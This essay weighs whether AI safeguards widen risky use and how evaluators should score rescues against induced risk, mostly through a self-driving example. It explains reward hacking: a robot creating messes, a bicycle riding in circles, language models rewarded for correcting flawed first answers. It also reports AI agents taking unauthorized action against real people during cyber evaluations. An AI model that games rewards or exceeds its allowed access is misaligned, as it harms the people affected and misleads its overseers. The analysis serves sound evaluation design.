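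Others reject the second premise, arguing that we could put a net under the climber. Cappelen and colleagues reply that measures to limit damage face the same obstacles as measures to prevent it, and may also delay the failure. They make an exception for handles fixed to the rock, which make a fall less likely and give the climber something to grab if she slips. Many real safeguards look more like handles than chalk. For example, monitoring that lets a company cut off an attacker can deter some attacks and limit the damage from others.

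The argument also covers only the first failure. Cappelen and colleagues discuss a terrorist who plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000 and a city of 400,000. We can save only the village. If we do, the first successful attack will kill 15 times as many people, but we should still save the village because the other attacks will happen whatever we do. They accept this but doubt that the same holds for AI. The destruction of the village might lead the town to protect itself, and AI that seems safe may attract funding that brings the final disaster closer.

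This is a real possibility, but it depends on a condition that the climber story leaves out. The early fall has to keep her off the cliff, or at least keep her from climbing as high. If she recovers and goes straight back up, withholding the chalk has only added an injury. Nobody knows whether a smaller AI disaster would lead governments to restrain more powerful systems. Someone who withholds safety measures in the hope that it would is also accepting at least 10,000 deaths for the sake of the warning.

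Another assumption in the story is that the climber will use any extra grip to go higher. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, has pointed out that people may adjust how they use AI to the safety they have achieved. A company could keep a model away from dangerous tasks until its safeguards were good enough, and the extra use would then bring little extra risk. Or it could expand use until the risk returned to its original level, like the drivers in Wilde's theory of risk homeostasis.

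### Whether safeguards lead to wider release

Anthropic provides the clearest evidence that safeguards can widen the use of powerful models. In May 2026 it said that no company, including itself, had safeguards strong enough to release models like Mythos Preview to the public. On June 2 it extended access to about 150 more organizations, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). A week later it released Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public, saying its new safeguards were robust enough. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) notes that the change took less than three months.

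Before launching GPT-6.2 Astra in November, OpenAI could not rule out that the model had reached "Critical", a level in its framework that includes being able to carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets without human help. OpenAI expanded its safeguard testing to make the safeguards suitable for deploying a model with such abilities. It launched Astra with a "Critical" rating, and Constantin reports that AISI's results support that rating.

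These companies gave safeguards as a reason for releasing their models, which supports the third premise of the argument about the climber. But we don't know what they would have done if the safeguards had not been ready. Anthropic expected many companies to have equally capable models soon, and might have felt pressure to release its own with weaker protection. In that case, the release would have happened anyway, and the safeguards made it safer. We could learn more by seeing how long a company holds back a valuable model when its safeguards keep failing tests. Anthropic's delay is some evidence that it was willing to wait, but not for very long.

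Releasing a model more widely doesn't necessarily cause more harm. In its report on misuse up to August 2026, Anthropic found no malicious use of Fable or Mythos-class models apart from one case of distillation. In the other cases, the attackers used its weaker models. This suggests that the new safeguards were working, although Fable 5 had been public for less than three months and the company could report only the misuse it had detected. The safeguards may also become less strict, because Anthropic says they sometimes block harmless requests and wants to reduce this.

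An older example is training from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the developer trains it to give more of the kind they prefer. Researchers developed it partly to make AI safer, and it also helped make ChatGPT a successful product. Paul Christiano, one of its inventors, wrote in his 2023 essay *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* that he thought this work had sped up AI only a little, because simpler methods worked nearly as well and companies would have adopted feedback training anyway as it became more important. He also argued that if researchers had avoided it, people would have underestimated AI for longer, and change would have been more sudden once they realized their mistake.

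Christiano knew the alternatives better than almost anyone, but he also had an obvious interest in concluding that his work had reduced risk. His main argument is that the work added little marginal risk because someone else would soon have done it. The weakness of this argument is that every researcher who makes AI more useful can say the same, and their combined work can still make the field move much faster.

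Safety work can also cause harm more directly. To find out whether a model can carry out an attack, testers have to let it try. AISI disclosed that AI agents took sustained, unauthorized action against real people and organizations during a routine cyber evaluation. It has since tightened the security of its evaluations. Martin reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta also reached real systems during security evaluations over the summer. An evaluator should count any resulting harm against the tests, and credit them with any harm that people avoided because of the test results.

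## Scoring rules and how they can be gamed

An evaluator who counts both the good and the harm a system does needs a rule for combining them. The choice of rule can change the harm, because companies design their products to score well.

The table shows scores under four rules for the fleet in which self-steering raises the number of risky trips from 10,000 to 40,000 out of a million, and for the milder case in which it rises only to 20,000. Each point is one crash avoided.

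| Rule | Score with 20,000 risky trips | Score with 40,000 risky trips |
|---|---|---|
| Count all rescues | +140 | +280 |
| Count only rescues from pre-existing risk | +70 | +70 |
| Take the net effect | +41 | −17 |
| Keep a ledger of dangers and rescues | 140 − 99 = +41 | 280 − 297 = −17 |

In the ledger, the evaluator credits the AI in full for every rescue but subtracts, for every risky trip it induced, the extra chance of a crash if nothing intervened. That extra chance is 1% − 0.01% = 0.99% per trip, so the evaluator subtracts 297 crashes for 30,000 induced trips.

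On average, the ledger matches the net effect because rescues on induced trips offset only part of the charge for those trips. The 210 rescues on those trips reduce the charge from 297 to 87, and the 70 rescues from pre-existing risk bring the total to −17. In a single year, the two scores can differ by chance.

The evaluator has to base the penalty on the danger before any rescue. If the evaluator penalized only the 0.29% risk that remains after the braking, the penalty would fall to 87 and the score would rise to +193. That would count the braking twice, once by reducing the penalty and again as credit for the rescue.

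The rules also require different information. A company can count all its rescues from its own log if it removes the false alarms. To count only rescues from pre-existing risk, an evaluator has to know who would have taken the risk anyway, and even a perfect count would be +70 whether the system induced no risky trips or 400,000. To calculate the net effect, the evaluator needs total crashes with and without the system but doesn't have to classify any trip. The ledger takes the most work because it requires the number of induced trips and the crash risk of both risky and ordinary trips, but engineers can also use it to see what to fix. In this example, the braking works well and the problem is that so many drivers stop watching the road.

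### Paying for rescues

If a company earns a point for each rescue, its score doubles when risky trips rise from 20,000 to 40,000, even though crashes rise from 158 to 216. This can happen without anyone at the company wanting it, because engineers who try two versions of driver monitoring and keep the one that logs more rescues will tend to keep the laxer one.

AI researchers know the problem from *reinforcement learning*, in which a program learns by trial and error to earn as much reward as it can. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), Amodei, Olah and colleagues imagined an office robot that earns reward for cleaning up messes and warned that it "may intentionally create work so it can earn more reward."

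Randløv and Alstrøm's *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (1998) describes a similar case. They rewarded a program for riding a bicycle toward a goal but did not penalize it for riding away. The program rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 meters around its starting point, earning reward whenever it moved closer to the goal.

In *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back*, Abbasloo and Cheng (2026) trained language models to answer a question, argue against the answer, and then decide whether to change it. Rewarding a model for correcting a flawed first answer gives it an incentive to start with a flawed one, and they report seeing this in their own system. They also tested an older method called SCoRe, in which the model answers, is warned that its answer may contain an error, and answers again. In the second half of training, each correct answer earns 1 point, and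 changing a wrong answer to a correct one earns a 10-point bonus. Two correct answers therefore earn 2 points in total, while a wrong answer followed by a correct one earns 11.

Even so, first answers became more accurate on average with both methods. One reason may be that the first half of SCoRe penalizes the model for moving far from its original first answers. A bad incentive doesn't always produce bad behavior, but developers have to check whether it has, as Abbasloo and Cheng did.

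Hospitals use a score called *failure to rescue*, which is the number of deaths after surgery divided by the number of patients who had complications. According to *Failure-to-rescue in surgical practice* (Varrella, Benzoni and colleagues, 2026), researchers introduced it in 1992 to explain why some hospitals had more deaths than others with similar complication rates. It is sensible for that purpose, but a poor measure of whether surgery is safe. Suppose two hospitals each operate on 1,000 people. In the first, 100 patients have complications and 10 die, a failure rate of 10%. In the second, 200 have complications and 15 die, so its failure rate is lower, at 7.5%, even though 50% more patients died.

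A hospital could also improve its score by counting milder complications. Varrella and colleagues note that broader definitions give lower failure rates, and they cite a review of 295 studies that found 131 different complications in use. A car company could do the same by counting every glance at a phone as a danger that its system handled safely.

### Rewarding changes in danger

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, found a way to give a program extra rewards without changing which strategy is best. The designer gives each situation *s* a number Φ(*s*), called its *potential*, which is higher for better situations. When the program moves from situation *s* to situation *s′*, it receives:

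extra reward = γΦ(*s′*) − Φ(*s*)

Here γ is the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less. Without discounting, γ is 1 and the extra reward is the change in potential. The bicycle then loses as much by riding away from the goal as it gained by approaching it. Ng and his coauthors also proved that any other kind of extra reward can make a worse strategy look best, unless the designer knows more about the problem.

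In lecture slides on the paper, Klassen (2016) gives an example in which a bicycle loses 1 point for each step and earns 100 for reaching the goal. If the designer adds 3 points for each step toward the goal, a step forward and a step back earn 3 − 2 = 1 point, so the bicycle can score more by going back and forth forever than by reaching the goal. If the designer also subtracts 3 points for each step away from the goal, the round trip loses 2 points, as it did before the designer added anything.

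The same formula works for the man asleep on the highway. The potential is the negative of the chance of a crash if nothing intervenes, calculated from the crash rates in the million trips.

| What happens | Chance of a crash before | Chance after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| He falls asleep because the car is steering | 0.01% | 1% | −0.0099 |
| The traffic ahead stops | 1% | 100% | −0.9900 |
| The car brakes and he wakes up | 100% | 0.01% | +0.9999 |
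| Total | | | 0 |

A company that earned a point per rescue would get 1 point for this drive and 10 points for ten such drives. With potentials, it would get zero however many there were. Counting only the first rescue of each driver would be a weaker fix. As *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) explains, a one-time bonus can't accumulate but can still change which behavior earns the most reward. The company could gain by putting each driver in danger once and then rescuing them.

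Extra rewards that total zero don't show that the ten minutes of sleep were safe. These rewards are added to the main score, which must include a penalty for every crash. If every trip begins and ends at the same potential, the extra rewards cancel out across the fleet, and the remaining comparison is between 216 crashes with the system and 199 without it.

The result also depends on when the scoring begins. If the evaluator starts when the man is already asleep, the same drive scores +0.0099, and if she starts when the traffic has stopped, it scores +0.9999. Starting late is fair if he would have been asleep anyway, but not if he fell asleep because of FSD. SCoRe's bonus has this flaw because it rewards the change from the first answer to the second, so the scoring starts when the model may already have made the error. If the bonus also gave 10 points for a correct first answer, two correct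 answers would score 12 points and a wrong answer followed by a correct one would still score 11.

*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) describes the same mistake with a robot that has to open the door of a house to go to the store. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. Suppose the designer penalizes the robot by comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment. The robot may be penalized for opening the door, but once the door is open, doing nothing also leads to a broken vase, so it has no reason to go back and close it. If the designer instead compares the outcome with what would have happened if the robot had done nothing from the beginning, the robot has a reason to close the door, because the vase would have stayed intact.

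That comparison can also lead an AI to undo its own rescue. Krakovna and colleagues imagine a robot that earns a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it falls off the end. After collecting the reward, the robot may put the vase back, because the vase would have broken if the robot had done nothing. They suggest rewarding the robot for an intact vase instead of for removing it from the belt. For cars, the reward would be for people getting home unhurt instead of for rescues.

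Deducting points for detected danger gives companies a reason not to look for it. Amodei and colleagues note that a robot rewarded for seeing no messes might close its eyes. Similarly, a company that loses points for every sleeping driver its cameras detect could improve its score by making the cameras less sensitive. Capping the points anyone can earn would not prevent this, just as Amodei and colleagues say a cap on rewards would not stop their robot from closing its eyes. An evaluator would do better to check a random sample of cabin video, with the owners' consent, and to count crashes from police and insurance records that the company does not control.

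### Whether to charge for induced risk

Tesla's score should reflect harm that happens when drivers look away. The drivers may be to blame for that choice, but a company can influence how many of them make it. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (Raji and Dobbe, 2024) discusses a fatal Autopilot crash in Florida in 2016. Federal investigators named the driver's overreliance on automation as a cause. They also found that the car's method of monitoring his hands on the wheel was not effective at keeping him engaged. If the score left out everything drivers chose to do, Tesla would get no credit for improving that monitoring.

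The argument has some force when an adult understands the risk and endangers only himself. An evaluator can respect his choice by reporting the harm to him separately from the harm to others and stating what he gained in rest or convenience. Leaving his crash out of the total would only make the system look safer than it is.

Nobody can measure induced risk precisely, but an evaluator who leaves it out has in effect estimated it at zero, which is often the least plausible figure. A rough estimate may be enough. In the example, the system breaks even if it induced about 71% of risky trips. If every reasonable estimate is below 50%, the evaluator can conclude that the system helps without knowing the exact share.

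The most serious worry is that developers will withhold useful products if they are held responsible for every danger people get into with them. They might well do so if an evaluator counted dangers but not rescues. When risky trips rise only to 20,000, such an evaluator would give −99 to a system that avoids 41 crashes overall. The ledger counts both and gives +41, so a developer has no reason to withhold the system unless it could sell something better, such as emergency braking alone.

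Uncertain estimates could lead an evaluator to set the penalties too high and discourage a good product. A limited release with careful measurement would be better than withholding the product until the estimates are exact. The evaluator should also count crashes among drowsy drivers who are denied assisted driving, since the company's log of assisted driving will not include them.

A compromise would be to penalize a company only for risk that it could foresee or that it encouraged, since it seems unfair to hold a strange misuse that nobody expected against it. By that standard, if a company offers FSD to a driver it has just classed as drowsy and he falls asleep, that risk should count against the company.

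But this rule can make a harmful system look good. Suppose the company could have foreseen 20,000 of the 30,000 induced risky trips. An evaluator who counts only those trips against the system but credits it with all 280 rescues gets 280 − 198 = +82. Even if she removes the 70 rescues on the unforeseen trips, as she should, the score is 210 − 198 = +12, although there are 17 more crashes than before. The rule would also reward companies for doing no research, since they could then call more of the harm unforeseeable.

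Foreseeability is therefore better suited to judging how a company behaved, and that judgment should become stricter as evidence accumulates. A company may be surprised the first time a driver defeats a cabin camera with sunglasses, but it should expect this by the hundredth time.

### Studies that could estimate the induced share

A carmaker that updates its cars over the internet could run a good study at little cost. Each month it would turn on a new system for a randomly chosen group of owners, and researchers would compare owners who had it with owners still waiting. They should group owners by whether the company had offered them the system, even if they never used it, and count every crash, whether or not the system was on.

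This comparison measures the net effect, and cameras in both groups' cars would measure the induced share. Researchers should have at least one group wait a year or more for the system, because complacency may develop slowly and the comparison ends once everyone has it.

Turning on the features separately would help to show which one causes the trouble. These are the numbers of crashes in the example for each combination:

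| | No self-steering | Self-steering |
|---|---|---|
| No emergency braking | 199 | 496 |
| Emergency braking | 129 | 216 |

Researchers can measure both effects without a car that steers itself but can't brake in an emergency, which no company should sell. Comparing cars with neither feature, with emergency braking only, and with both shows that the braking prevents 70 crashes and that adding self-steering then causes 87 more.

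Researchers can also vary what people believe about their protection. *Accounting for Behavior in Treatment Effects* (Chassang, Snowberg and colleagues, 2015) proposes a medical trial with two rounds of random assignment. Some patients learn that they have a high chance of getting the drug, and others a low chance. Within each group, researchers then randomly assign patients to the drug or a placebo. Any difference between the two placebo groups comes from what the patients expected, since none of them received the drug.

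No one had run such a trial, so Chassang and colleagues compared six existing antidepressant trials in which the chance of getting the drug ranged from 50% to 70%. Patients with a higher chance were less likely to drop out, which suggests that the odds affected their behavior. The drug paroxetine seemed to help only when combined with whatever else those patients did differently. The patients in the six trials may have differed in other ways, so this evidence is only suggestive.

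Emergency braking would suit this design because drivers rarely notice it, unlike self-steering. Researchers could tell some drivers that their car probably has this feature and others that it probably doesn't, then compare how often each group looks at a phone. Making people overconfident on public roads would be wrong, so researchers should run the experiment in a simulator or on a test track.

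A cheaper method is to record the same drivers before and after they get the system. Suppose cameras find 100 risky trips per 10,000 before and 400 after. Over the same months, risky trips among similar drivers without the system rise from 100 to 110, perhaps because the nights are longer. Subtracting 110 from 400 leaves about 290 risky trips that the system induced, or 73% of the total. That is slightly above the break-even share and amounts to about 7 extra crashes per million trips. The cameras have to work equally well in both periods, which rules out any detector that switches off when the car is steering. Researchers should also keep the cameras on when drivers steer for themselves, to catch habits that carry over.

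### A template for reporting

A company could report the results in five lines. The example below is for the fleet with 40,000 risky trips. It assumes that 1,000 drivers made the million trips in a year and that the crashes involved pedestrians in the same proportions as in the earlier example.

| Line | Entry |
|---|---|
| Gross count | 280 rescues |
| Estimated induced share | 75% of risky trips |
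| Net effect per person | 0.017 more crashes per driver per year |
| Harm to bystanders | 35 more crashes that hurt pedestrians |
| Compared with the rescue function alone | 87 more crashes than with emergency braking alone |

The gross count is worth keeping because it shows that the braking works. The net effect is measured per person so that it includes crashes on extra trips. The line for bystanders matters because crashes that hurt people in the cars fall by 18, while those that hurt pedestrians rise by 35. A buyer who read only about their own safety would think the system was an improvement.

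The last line would compare a companion chatbot with a program that only makes crisis referrals. For software that reads scans, it could compare showing the marks from the start with hiding them at first, as in the MASAI trial.

Amodei and colleagues suggest that several measures combined may be harder to game than one, though a single flaw can distort them all. If every line of the report depended on the company's own cabin camera, a weak camera would make the whole report look better. Each estimate therefore needs a source and a range. A company that has not measured the induced share should give the net effect at both extremes, which in this example are 280 fewer crashes and 116 more.
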